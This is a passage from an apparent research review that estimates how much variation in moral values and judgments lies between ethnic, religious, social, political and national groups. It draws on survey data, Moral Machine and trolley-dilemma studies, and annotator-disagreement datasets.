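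Desmet and colleagues then had to decide what counts as an ethnic group. The survey recorded both ethnicity and language, and either one can miss the divisions that matter. In Zambia, more than 99% of respondents were Black, but they spoke 18 languages. In Venezuela, everyone spoke Spanish, but people differed by race. For each country, they chose whichever variable gave group sizes closer to two standard classifications of the world's ethnic groups, so they grouped Zambians by language and Venezuelans by race.

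A poor choice of groups would make the share too small, because people would be sorted into groups that mean little to them. As a check, Desmet and colleagues used Afrobarometer, a survey of 20 African countries that asks people directly what tribe or ethnic group they belong to. Ethnicity significantly predicted answers to 57% of its questions, close to the 62% for sub-Saharan Africa in the main data. In Lesotho, where Afrobarometer recorded clans of a single people, the figure was only 10%.

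Ethnicity significantly predicted answers to 43% of questions across all countries, but it explained very little of the variation in answers. Age, sex, education and income together accounted for 2.7% of that variation on average, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%. In a country with six ethnic groups and 1,500 respondents, ethnicity has to add only about 0.7 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The average addition of 1.4 points was therefore enough to reach significance on many questions, though it barely helps predict what one person will say.

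Desmet and colleagues measured the share directly by calculating F_ST in 76 countries, using only questions asked in at least 50 countries. The average was 1.2%. Two random people from the same country gave different answers to a random question about 53% of the time, compared with about 52% for two people who also belonged to the same ethnic group. The 1.2% is probably a little too high, since sampling error alone would produce about 0.3% with six groups and 1,500 respondents.

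The survey's questions can detect group differences. When Desmet and colleagues treated countries as the groups, the share between groups rose to 7.4%, about six times as large. Even India's ethnic share, the highest of any country at 5.9%, was lower than the share between countries.

The index could also understate the share of disagreement that lies between groups. F_ST treats the points on a scale as unrelated categories, so it counts answers of 1 and 2 as being as different as answers of 1 and 10, which tends to inflate disagreement within groups. This may be one reason why 7.4% is lower than many other estimates for countries. The index can't be the only reason the result for ethnicity is small, because ethnicity also added only 1.6 points in the regressions, which treat scale answers as numbers.

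The importance of ethnicity varies a good deal by region but hardly at all by topic. It significantly predicted answers to 67% of questions in South Asia and 17% in Latin America. F_ST between ethnic groups stayed between 1.0% and 1.7% under all seven of the survey's headings, with national identity highest and religion and morals next. Countries, by contrast, differ over three times as much on sexuality as on science and technology. Ethnic differences may vary less by topic because ethnic groups in the same country live under the same laws and mostly share the same schools and media.

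Ethnic diversity is therefore a poor guide to diversity of values. Across the 76 countries, the correlation between the two was −0.03. Pakistan and Egypt are ethnically diverse but fairly uniform in their values, while Germany and South Korea are the reverse. Diversity of values was greater in more democratic countries (a correlation of 0.59) and richer ones (0.38), and lower in countries with a larger proportion of Muslims (−0.60).

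### Ethnicity, values and civil war

A small share can still have large consequences. A gap of 20 percentage points gives a between-group share of only 4%, but it can mean that one ethnic group backs a policy by 70% to 30% while another is evenly split. Desmet and colleagues asked whether such differences make civil war more likely, and compared three possible sources of tension:

- ethnic diversity, or the chance that two random people belong to different ethnic groups
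- cultural diversity, or the chance that they answer a survey question differently
- overlap, or how far ethnic groups differ in their answers, which they measured mainly with their chi-squared index.

They used the three measures to predict whether a country was in a civil war in a given year, in up to 69 countries between 1945 and 1999. A conflict counted as a civil war if it killed more than 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year on average. They also controlled for income, population, terrain, oil, democracy, region and whether the country had been at war the year before.

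Of the three measures, only overlap between ethnicity and culture was associated with more war. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap raised the probability of war by 2.2 percentage points, which is about 15% of the 14.2% average in the sample. It raised the probability of a new war breaking out, which is much rarer, by about 25%. Ethnic diversity had no significant effect. Cultural diversity was associated with about 10% less war per standard deviation, perhaps because tolerant societies let people differ. In the published version, Desmet and colleagues also report that governments provide public goods less well where ethnicity and culture overlap.

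The main weakness is that the surveys ran from 1981 to 2008, after many of the wars, and a war between ethnic groups could itself make their values diverge. Desmet and colleagues ran three checks for this. The first kept only the questions on which a country's diversity of answers had been stable over time, the second covered only the years after 1970, and the third combined those years with the answers of people born before 1950. The estimated effect of overlap was 10%, 15% and 13%, respectively. These results are somewhat reassuring, but none of the checks measures values before the fighting started. The effect also nearly doubles when the model includes the other two measures of diversity, so its exact size depends on the choice of model.

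Groups other than ethnic ones may also matter for conflict. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* measures cultural distances between regions, religions, levels of education and income groups as well as ethnic groups, using World Values Survey data from more than 260,000 people in 95 countries. It links greater distance between a country's regions to more conflict.

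### Religion

For two groups of equal size, the average overlaps that Hanel and colleagues found mean that about 1.5% of the variation in values lies between religious denominations and 4% between countries. The largest religious gap was between Evangelicals and Hindus on whether violence, such as a man beating his wife, can be justified. Hindus were less opposed, and the 66% overlap means that 16% of the variation lies between the two groups.

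These comparisons pool people from all over the world, so they mix religion with country. Most Hindus live in India, so a difference between Hindus and Evangelicals is partly a difference between India and the places where Evangelicals live. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, separated the two by calculating F_ST between religious groups both within and across countries, using data on 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a religion and a level of commitment to it were more alike, both within a country and across borders. This held after excluding questions explicitly about religion, and after adjusting for demographic differences and for the geographic and linguistic distance between groups. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled one another.

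Country still predicted values better than religion did. Polish Catholics would typically be closer in values to other Poles than to Catholics in the Philippines. The religions being compared also matter. LSE's *religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, a summary of the study, reports that Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite similar to non-religious people in many respects, while Hindus, Druze and people who worship their ancestors differed greatly from them.

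Two people recorded as Catholic in a survey can have very different views on how important religion is. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, by Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues, compared countries on the importance people give to religion, family, friends, leisure, work and politics, using about 600,000 interviews from 117 countries. Countries differed most on religion, even among people of the same denomination. Bentzen and colleagues also point out that their index covers all groups at once, whereas White and colleagues' index compares two groups at a time, so values of the two indices are not directly comparable.

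*A Threat to the Occident?* compares the values of Muslim immigrants with those of Christian and non-religious natives in four Western European countries. Muslims gave the most weight to tradition, conformity and security, followed by Christians and then non-religious people. Muslims' high scores were most marked in Sweden and less so in France and Belgium. Because the Muslims were immigrants and the others were natives, some of the gap may come from migration or from the immigrants' countries of origin.

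### Education and class

Some researchers think that people's values differ more by social class than by nationality. Greenfield (2013), in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, argues that values adapt to living conditions such as wealth, schooling, and whether people live in a city or a village. These conditions vary widely within every country so, on this view, values do too. Values should then differ between social strata in the same country but be similar within the same stratum across countries.

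Data on individuals give little support to the first prediction. In Desmet and colleagues' regressions, education, income, age and sex together explained less than 3% of the variation within countries. The true influence of social conditions is probably larger, because the survey measures education and income only roughly and the regressions left out urbanisation, which Greenfield also stresses. But it would have to be many times larger to account for most of the disagreement within countries.

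The second prediction does no better, since Hanel and colleagues found that countries differ more than income groups do. The average overlap between two income groups, or between two educational levels, corresponds to a share of only about 0.3%. Even the widest gaps were moderate. People with no formal education and people with a university degree overlapped by 74% on sexual morality, a share of about 10%, and graduates were the more permissive. On the left–right scale, the second-poorest and the richest of ten income groups overlapped by 79%, a share of about 7%. (Taras and colleagues did find a large role for occupation in work values, but from the averages of whole samples.)

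Education seems to move people in a common direction. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) uses data on 268,992 people in 95 countries. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The more education people had, the closer their answers were to those typical of Western Europe and the English-speaking countries, but they were not significantly closer to those of China, Russia or India. Income and people's own sense of their social status did not show the same pattern. This is some evidence against theories that growing wealth causes Western values, and it suggests that schooling, or something that goes with it, matters more than money.

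If educated people everywhere lean towards Western values, a survey of students will make countries look more alike than they are. Several of the studies that found small differences between countries relied partly or mostly on students, so their estimates of the share of disagreement between countries may be too low.

Greenfield also argues that differences in values should have shrunk between countries and grown within them, because globalisation has brought cities, schools and the internet to nearly every country while widening the gap between rich and poor within countries. Greenfield thinks this change helps explain why Hofstede treated countries as units of shared values in 1980, while Fischer and Schwartz found in 2011 that most variation lies within countries. But Hofstede estimated that only 4.2% of the variation lay between countries, so most of it was already within countries in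 1980. Jackson and Medvedev's finding that national values have diverged since 1981 also goes against the prediction that differences between countries would shrink.

Another part of Greenfield's argument fits the data better. Greenfield argues that as societies become richer and more urban, people value being unique more and differ more from one another. For example, over more than a century, American parents have chosen increasingly varied names for their children. Such differences would add to the variation within classes. They would also explain why Desmet and colleagues found more diversity of values in richer countries, although their comparison does not show how any country changed over time.

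### Sex

Research on sex differences in morality often uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness are about how individuals treat one another, and the other three are about holding a group together. *Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) found that women consistently put more weight than men on care, fairness and purity. According to a review of such studies, *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, the sexes did not differ significantly on loyalty or authority.

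The main data came from more than 300,000 visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where people can take psychological tests. About three-quarters of them were in the United States. In a sample that large, a between-group share of about 0.001% is statistically significant, so a consistent difference need not be large. The gap between women and men was widest for care, but that gap was narrower in a second sample of 11,969 people. In a Swedish sample that the review describes, women again scored higher on care and fairness but not on purity.

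Men and women barely differ on broader measures of values. The average overlap on Hanel and colleagues' 22 variables corresponds to about 0.1% of the variation lying between the sexes. The widest gap was in how much people value excitement and adventure, which men rated higher. The overlap there was 90%, a share of 1.6%. These variables do not include the moral foundations, so the share for care could be higher.

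Atari and colleagues found larger sex differences in moral judgement in individualist and gender-equal societies, contrary to what one would expect if unequal treatment were the main cause. An estimate from Sweden of how much moral disagreement lies between the sexes could therefore be too high for a less gender-equal country.

### Political identity

Political identity explains more of the variation in moral concerns than any of the demographic groupings above do on a typical question. Most of the evidence relates the same five moral foundations to where people place themselves on a left-right or liberal-conservative scale. The results are usually correlations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other can explain, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 9%.

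A 2021 meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues combined 89 samples, more than half of them American, with 226,674 people in total. Liberals scored higher on care and fairness, and conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) combined 175 samples from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan, with 96,851 people in total. The average correlations between political identity and these values were similar in size to those in the 2021 meta-analysis.

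| Moral foundation | Correlation with right-wing or conservative identity | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% |

These shares use every point on the political scale. Comparing only the left half of the population with the right half ignores the difference between a moderate and a radical. If both measures follow a bell curve, this lowers each share by about a third, so the 15% for authority becomes about 10%. However, a straight-line fit can miss part of the pattern, for instance if people at both extremes differ from the centre in the same way.

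The correlations also vary widely between samples. The variation that Castilla-Estévez reports for authority implies that the true correlation is between about 0.08 and 0.63 in most samples, or from less than 1% to 40% of the variance. Some of this variation comes from methods. Kivikangas and colleagues found higher correlations among visitors to YourMorals.org than in other samples. They also found that purity correlates more strongly with a liberal–conservative scale than with a left–right one, while the opposite is true of care. Loyalty, authority and purity were more strongly related to social conservatism than to economic conservatism.

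Culture accounts for some of the rest. Castilla-Estévez found that people with different political identities differ more on fairness and authority in countries that put more weight on the individual or on equality, and less on purity in countries with more traditional values. Culture had no detectable effect on their differences over care or loyalty. Political labels also mean different things in different places. In Taiwan, for example, party politics is partly about relations with China, so a person's place on the political scale may be a weaker guide to their morals.

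### Demographic and attitudinal labels

Political identity is an attitudinal label, unlike demographic labels such as sex, age and ethnicity. People who call themselves conservative are already reporting something about their values, and their answers to a questionnaire about respect for authority partly repeat that information. Political identity and the questionnaire answers should therefore correlate more strongly with each other than either does with sex.

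If researchers sorted people into groups by whether they think abortion is wrong, the between-group share on that question would be 100%, but the researchers would learn nothing about what causes the disagreement. Grouping people by party creates a milder version of this problem, since parties campaign on abortion and voters who care about it can switch parties. The problem doesn't arise when comparing men and women, because people don't choose their sex based on their views on abortion.

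The two kinds of label overlap. Most people inherit a religion, but they can leave it if they stop agreeing with it, and White and colleagues grouped people by religious commitment as well as by affiliation. Education and income also depend partly on choices that reflect a person's values. The more freely people can choose a label to match their opinions, the better it should generally predict those opinions. An attitudinal label may well be more useful for guessing what someone thinks, but its ability to predict opinions is weaker evidence that belonging to the group shapes them.

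### Have American groups moved apart?

In *The Cultural Divide* (2021), Desmet and Wacziarg used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972, and divided people in eleven ways, including by sex, religion, ethnic origin, income, education and region. Differences between groups made up a very small share of the variation in answers throughout. Averaged over all groupings and questions, that share fell until the late 1990s and then grew until the data ended in 2018.

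Overall disagreement among Americans also increased somewhat after 1993, although it barely changed on many issues. When total disagreement grows, the between-group share can rise only if variation between groups grows faster than variation within them. So the groups moved apart, but the differences between them were very small at first. An average over eleven groupings can also hide a large change in one of them.

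### The groupings compared

The table lists the shares for the groupings in this section. Only figures with the same letter are comparable, because they come from the same data and formula. Figures marked C are for two groups of equal size with the average overlap for that grouping, based on pooled data from people in 60 countries.

| Grouping | What the share measures | Share | Comparable set |
|---|---|---|---|
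| Ethnicity, within countries | Average F_ST across survey questions, Desmet and colleagues | 1.2% | A |
| Country | Same | 7.4% | A |
| Age, sex, education and income together | Average variation explained within countries, Desmet and colleagues | 2.7% | B |
| Ethnicity, in addition to those four | Same | 1.4% | B |
| Country | Share from average overlap on 22 variables, Hanel and colleagues | 4% | C |
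| Religious denomination | Same | 1.5% | C |
| Income, education or age | Same | 0.3% each | C |
| Sex | Same | 0.1% | C |
| Political identity | Squared correlation with five moral foundations, Castilla-Estévez | 2–15% | D |
| Political party, United States | Share on whether abortion is wrong, from Pew's percentages | 22% | E |
| Sex, United States | Same | 0.5% | E |

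## How much do country and demographics explain in moral dilemma studies?

In studies of moral dilemmas, people's country of residence probably accounts for only a few percent of the variation in their choices, and their sex for well under 1%. Most of the variation is among people from the same country who face the same dilemma.

Unlike most value surveys, dilemma studies let researchers change one detail of a case and see whether the answers change. They can therefore compare how readily people in different countries accept a harmful act and whether the same details affect their answers.

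### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), analysed 39.6 million decisions made on a website by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes would kill. The choices involved nine comparisons: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the old, women or men, the fit or the less fit, people of higher or lower status, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, passengers or pedestrians, and staying on course or swerving.

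For each choice, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared one side than the other. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Since one side always survives, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the time.

About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these had an effect above 0.1 on any of the nine preferences. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters, and people one standard deviation more religious were 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets. The paper is not clear about the units. If we read these numbers as probabilities, which gives the largest possible effects, the gap between men and women is 6 percentage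 points and explains about 0.4% of the variation in choices between male and female characters. Religiosity would explain about 5% of the variation in choices between humans and pets, if people spare the humans 80% of the time.

Awad and colleagues put more weight on their finding that no characteristic split people into camps with opposite preferences. For instance, both men and women tended to spare women.

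The visitors were volunteers, mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting cannot correct for other factors that lead people to visit such a website.

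### Why clusters of countries do not give a share

The best-known result of the Moral Machine is a map that groups countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one.

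The clusters show which countries resemble one another, but not how much of the disagreement lies between countries. Awad and colleagues reduced each of 130 countries to nine averages, one for each preference, and grouped countries whose averages were similar. Averaging removed the differences among people in the same country, and we cannot calculate the between-country share of disagreement without them.

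They also standardised each preference across countries, which removes information about how far apart the countries are. Suppose people in three countries spare the young 74%, 75% and 76% of the time, and people in three other countries do so 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. Standardising each set gives identical scores, but the between-country share is under 0.1% in the first set and about 14% in the second.

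The project's public website rescales the results in a similar way, as *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains. The country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. On sparing more lives, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japanese visitors still tended to spare the larger group, though less than visitors from the other countries did, so a score of 0.00 does not mean indifference.

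The clusters still match established cultural groupings better than a random sorting of countries would, and people in countries culturally closer to the United States in the World Values Survey tended to make choices closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). But country averages can form a stable pattern even when the choices of individuals in different countries overlap almost completely.

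To find the between-country share, we also need the spread within each country. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) describes a way to estimate it from Moral Machine data. The model gives each respondent their own set of moral weights, which vary around a norm for their country, and estimates both the norm and the variance around it. For each weight, the between-country share would then be the variance of the norms across countries divided by the total variance.

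### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The same website had a "classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person:

- in Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person
- in Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person
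- in Footbridge, the man can push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had judged all three dilemmas. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Switch (country average 81%), less willing in Loop (72%) and least willing in Footbridge (51%).

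Countries agreed on the order but differed in how many people accepted each sacrifice. Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020) reports that 82% of participants in Germany approved of the sacrifice in Switch, similar to most Western countries, compared with 58% in China. In Footbridge, the rates were 66% in Vietnam, 49% in Germany and 32% in China.

The choice of countries can make East and West look further apart than they are. Earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan. The United States is among the Western countries most willing to accept the sacrifice, and China and Japan are among the least willing in Asia.

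### From acceptance rates to a share

Country rates convert easily into a between-group share. If a proportion p of all answers are yes, the total variance is p(1 − p). The variance between countries is the variance of their rates, so

between-country share = variance of country rates ÷ p(1 − p)

Suppose the average rate is 50% and the standard deviation of the country rates is 10 percentage points. The variance of the country rates is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so country accounts for 4% of the total variance.

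The table applies the formula to the three dilemmas. For the same spread of rates, the share is largest for Switch, where the average is furthest from 50%.

| Standard deviation of country rates | Switch (81% accept) | Loop (72%) | Footbridge (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 8 points | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 points | 6.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

For Footbridge, we can estimate the standard deviation of country rates from their range. If 42 rates follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.4 standard deviations apart. China and Vietnam differ by 34 points. If they are the two extremes, the standard deviation is just under 8 points and the share of variance between countries is about 2.4%. If some countries lie beyond them, the share is higher, but the standard deviation would have to be 10 points for it to reach 4%. Even if we compare only China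 and Vietnam, as two groups of equal size, the share is 12%.

Sampling error barely affects this estimate. Every country had at least 200 participants, so chance adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the share.

The weight given to each country can matter more. Suppose that 58% of people accept the sacrifice in one country and 82% in each of the others. The share is about 0.9% if all 42 countries count equally, but about 6% if that one country makes up a quarter of the total, as it might if we weighted countries by population. Weighting by the number of participants would give more weight to Europe and the Americas, where many participants lived.

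The unusual sample could also distort the share. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% were college-educated. Such an educated sample could make the share too low, as with surveys of students, but the share could be too high if the website attracted different kinds of people in different countries.

The formula also gives a rough limit for the Moral Machine. In the 87 countries that the 2018 paper plots against a measure of individualism, the gap in favour of sparing the young is between 0.3 and 0.7, which means people spare the young between 65% and 85% of the time. If countries were spread evenly over that range, the between-country share would be about 2%. Even with half the countries at each end, it would be about 5%.

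Country averages can correlate strongly with a social factor even when little of the total variation lies between countries. In the trolley study, Awad and colleagues found that acceptance of the sacrifice in Footbridge correlated at 0.64 across 23 countries with relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. They suggest that people avoid opinions that might make them seem untrustworthy where friends are hard to replace. Squaring the correlation shows that relational mobility accounts for 41% of the variation between countries. If 4% of all variation lies between countries, it accounts for less than 2% of the variation among individuals.

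### Acceptance and what sways people

Countries can differ in how often people accept a sacrifice, or in how much a detail of the case changes their answers. In Germany, 82% of participants accept the sacrifice in Switch and 49% in Footbridge, compared with 58% and 32% in China. Chinese participants are much less willing to sacrifice someone in either case, but acceptance falls by a fairly similar amount in both countries (33 points in Germany and 26 in China).

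If we treat the two countries and the two dilemmas as equal in size, the variation in answers splits as follows:

- 4% is due to the difference between the countries
- 9% is due to the difference between the dilemmas
- 0.1% is due to the group-by-item interaction, which here means that the change of dilemma matters more in Germany than in China
- 87% remains among people in the same country judging the same dilemma.

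Other pairs of countries may show a larger interaction. Awad and colleagues found that the drop from Switch to Loop was about the same in countries with large samples, so most of its apparent variation between countries was probably due to chance. The drop from Loop to Footbridge still varied among these countries, so culture seems to influence how people react to pushing someone to their death.

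Switch and Footbridge differ in two ways. In Footbridge, the man uses personal force (his own physical effort) against the victim. The harm is also intentional, because the victim's body stops the trolley. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested the two factors separately in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, with 27,502 participants in 45 countries. Participants rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 9.

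Personal force and intention each made the act less acceptable in all three groups of countries (Western, Southern and Eastern). An earlier American study had also found that personal force matters more when the harm is intentional. Bago and colleagues confirmed this combined effect in the Western countries, but the evidence was less clear elsewhere. To confirm it, they required a Bayes factor above 10, meaning that the data fit the hypothesis that the effect exists more than 10 times better than the hypothesis that it does not. In their main analysis of the trolley dilemmas, the Bayes factor was about 150 billion for the Western countries, 9.4 for the Southern and 0.6 for the Eastern.

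The data don't settle whether the combined effect exists in the East, since a value of 0.6 is close to 1 and barely favours either hypothesis. The main analysis also left out 81% of the participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks or already knowing the trolley problem. That left only 690 people in the Southern group for this test, instead of the planned 1,800. With everyone included, the evidence for the combined effect became strong in the East too for the trolley problem, but not for a similar story about a speedboat.

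Bago and colleagues expected both factors to matter more in collectivist countries, but their main tests of this were inconclusive. Other aspects of culture may matter more. *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* (Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana, 2025) combined 57 samples from 23 countries and found that personal force had a smaller effect in cultures that value mastery (ambition and control over one's surroundings), cultures with a stronger belief in outside forces such as fate, and "tight" cultures, which enforce their norms strictly. It is hard to tell which of these three traits is responsible, because there are so few countries and cultural traits tend to occur together.

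### What repeated judgments reveal

In the German and Chinese example, 87% of the variation was among people in the same country judging the same dilemma. If each person judges only one dilemma, we can't tell what that 87% consists of. Some people may be more willing to accept sacrifices in general, others may object only to that particular case, and some answers may be careless. Separating these explanations requires the same people to judge several cases, ideally judging each case more than once.

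Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral relevance varies due to inter-individual and intra-individual differences*, used such a design, though for technologies rather than dilemmas. Participants read about six uses of big data, including a plane that photographs a city every second to help solve crimes. For each one, they stated how far their position was connected to their core moral beliefs, and how far to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. These two ratings per topic make it possible to separate a person's reaction to that topic from error. The model treats each rating as a sum:

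rating = overall average + person + topic + person-by-topic + error

The person term is high for someone who sees most technologies as moral issues, and the topic term is high for a technology that most people see as a moral issue. The person-by-topic term captures what is particular to one person's view of one technology, such as a strong moral objection to police surveillance from someone who rarely moralises.

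| Source of variation | US sample 1 (376 people) | US sample 2 (621) | Multi-country sample (589) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 34% | 29% | 24% | 29% |
| Topic | 6% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Person by topic | 41% | 50% | 56% | 49% |
| Error | 19% | 11% | 18% | 16% |

The largest part, about half, is person by topic, so people differ less in how much they moralise overall than in which technologies they moralise. From the averages in the table, one person's ratings of two different technologies should correlate at only 29 ÷ (29 + 49 + 16) = 0.31. Two ratings of the same technology by the same person should correlate at (29 + 49) ÷ (29 + 49 + 16) = 0.83, close to the 0.81 to 0.89 in the three samples.

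The split also limits what a group label can explain. If a group moralises every technology more than other people do, the difference is part of the person term, so it could reach at most 29%, and only if the label explained all the overall differences between people. If a group moralises only some technologies more, the difference is mostly part of the person-by-topic term, and averaging over topics would hide it. Region had no significant effect on the ratings in the multi-country sample, but this was a weak test because over 90% of the participants were European.

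These percentages may not carry over to other moral judgments. The ratings measure how strongly people see an issue as a moral one, and two people who both see surveillance as a deeply moral issue may be on opposite sides. The six topics are also fairly alike, and topic would account for much more of the variance if they ranged from murder to white lies. Participants gave the two ratings of each technology one after the other, so a passing mood or a misread description would affect both and count as person-by-topic variance instead of error.

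### Harmless but offensive acts

Some group differences depend on the kind of act. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias asked 360 people in Brazil and the United States about acts that offend but harm nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, considered them morally wrong. People of lower social class condemned them more than people of higher class did. However, the researchers chose only people of high and low status, so the results do not show how much of the disagreement within either country lies between classes.

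Americans still disagree widely about such acts. *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* (Over, 2025) reports how Americans rated 323 scenarios from 0 (fine) to 5 (extremely unethical). In one, a person cooks and eats their dog after a car has killed it. Of 118 people, 26% gave this the highest rating and 8% the lowest. At least one person chose each extreme in 77% of the scenarios, but with over a hundred raters, one careless answer at each end is enough to produce that result. The standard deviation is better evidence of disagreement, and it averaged about 1.2 points, not far below the 1.46 expected if ratings were spread evenly over the whole scale.

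## How much annotator disagreement do demographic groups explain?

When people rate texts for toxicity, offensiveness or social acceptability, characteristics such as their sex, age and ethnicity usually explain less than 5% of the variation in the ratings, and rarely more than 10%. Much of the rest arises because some texts are worse than others. Among ratings of the same text, these characteristics explain roughly 1–15% of the variation, and part of that is probably due to chance.

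### Who rates what

*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) gives an example of annotator disagreement from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday moral rules. Five annotators judged how many people would agree with the rule "It's okay to have abortion." Three called it controversial, one called it a common belief, and one answered that people occasionally think this. Two of the five were white women with a high-school education, and they gave different answers.

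Every rating thus belongs to both a text and an annotator. Some texts get high ratings from nearly everyone, and some annotators give high ratings to nearly everything. An analysis that ignores which text was rated will count the difference between an insult and a compliment as disagreement, and one that ignores who rated it will treat 50 ratings by one strict person as ratings by 50 strict people. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) therefore recommends multilevel models, which can estimate the variation between texts and between annotators at the same time.

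### A regression on ten datasets

The broadest estimate comes from Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, who ran the same regression on ten datasets. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + annotator's characteristics + text + remainder

The characteristics are fixed effects. The model estimates one number for each, such as the average gap between women and men, and applies the same gap to every text. The text is a random effect, so each text has its own shift up or down, which the model treats like the group shifts in the ICC. The remainder contains everything else, including each annotator's personal habits and careless answers.

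The marginal R squared is then the share of the variation that the characteristics explain:

marginal R² = variance due to characteristics ÷ (variance due to characteristics + variance due to texts + variance of the remainder)

Hu and Collier also report a conditional R squared, which adds the variance due to texts to the numerator. The difference between the two R squared values is the share of variance due to texts.

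Hu and Collier's text gives the range of the marginal R squared as 1.4–10.6%, but the lowest value in their table is 0.5%. The last column below, calculated from their figures, divides the first share by the variation that remains after leaving out variation between texts. The result is roughly the explained share of disagreement about the same text.

| What annotators rated | Dataset | Characteristics (marginal R²) | Texts | Characteristics, among ratings of the same text |
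|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Kumar | 10.6% | 24% | 14% |
| Social acceptability | Social Chemistry 101 | 9.7% | 34% | 15% |
| Irony | EPIC | 9.1% | 20% | 11% |
| Toxicity | Sap | 4.5% | 57% | 10% |
| Sentiment | Diaz | 3.6% | 29% | 5% |
| Social bias | SBIC | 3.1% | 73% | 11% |
| Offensiveness | POPQUORN | 2.9% | 29% | 4% |
| Toxicity | NLPositionality | 1.7% | 42% | 3% |
| Politeness | POPQUORN | 1.4% | 44% | 3% |
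| Social acceptability | NLPositionality | 0.5% | 51% | 1% |

For some datasets, the share in the last column is much higher. In SBIC, a collection of social media posts, the characteristics explain only 3% of all variation, mainly because the posts differ so much from one another. They explain about 11% of the disagreement about any one post. Still, at least 85% of the disagreement about the same text remains unexplained in every dataset.

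The datasets also record different characteristics. The Kumar, Sap and Diaz datasets include some of the annotators' attitudes. The Kumar dataset, which Orlikowski and colleagues also used, includes behaviour as well, such as the kinds of websites people visit. The 10.6% for the Kumar dataset is therefore not a purely demographic share.

### Why two acceptability datasets disagree

Social Chemistry 101 and NLPositionality both measure how acceptable people find everyday behaviour, using texts from Reddit. Yet the annotators' characteristics explain 9.7% of the variation in one and 0.5% in the other.

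The texts don't explain the gap, which is just as wide among ratings of the same text (15% and 1%). The mix of annotators should have had the opposite effect, because demographic groups should normally explain a smaller share of the disagreement when annotators are more alike. The Social Chemistry 101 annotators were mostly American and, according to Wan and colleagues, mostly white, while the NLPositionality annotators came from 87 countries.

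Missing information could be part of the explanation, since a regression can't estimate how much disagreement an unrecorded characteristic explains. The NLPositionality annotators were volunteers, and Hu and Collier note that much of their personal information is unavailable.

Another possible reason is that a few annotators rated many texts in Social Chemistry 101. Suppose demographic characteristics have no effect, but some annotators are stricter than others. If there are only 30 annotators, the strict ones will by chance include too many women or too many older people, and this will appear in the regression as an effect of sex or age. Collecting more ratings from the same 30 people does not reduce this error, because its size depends on the number of people.

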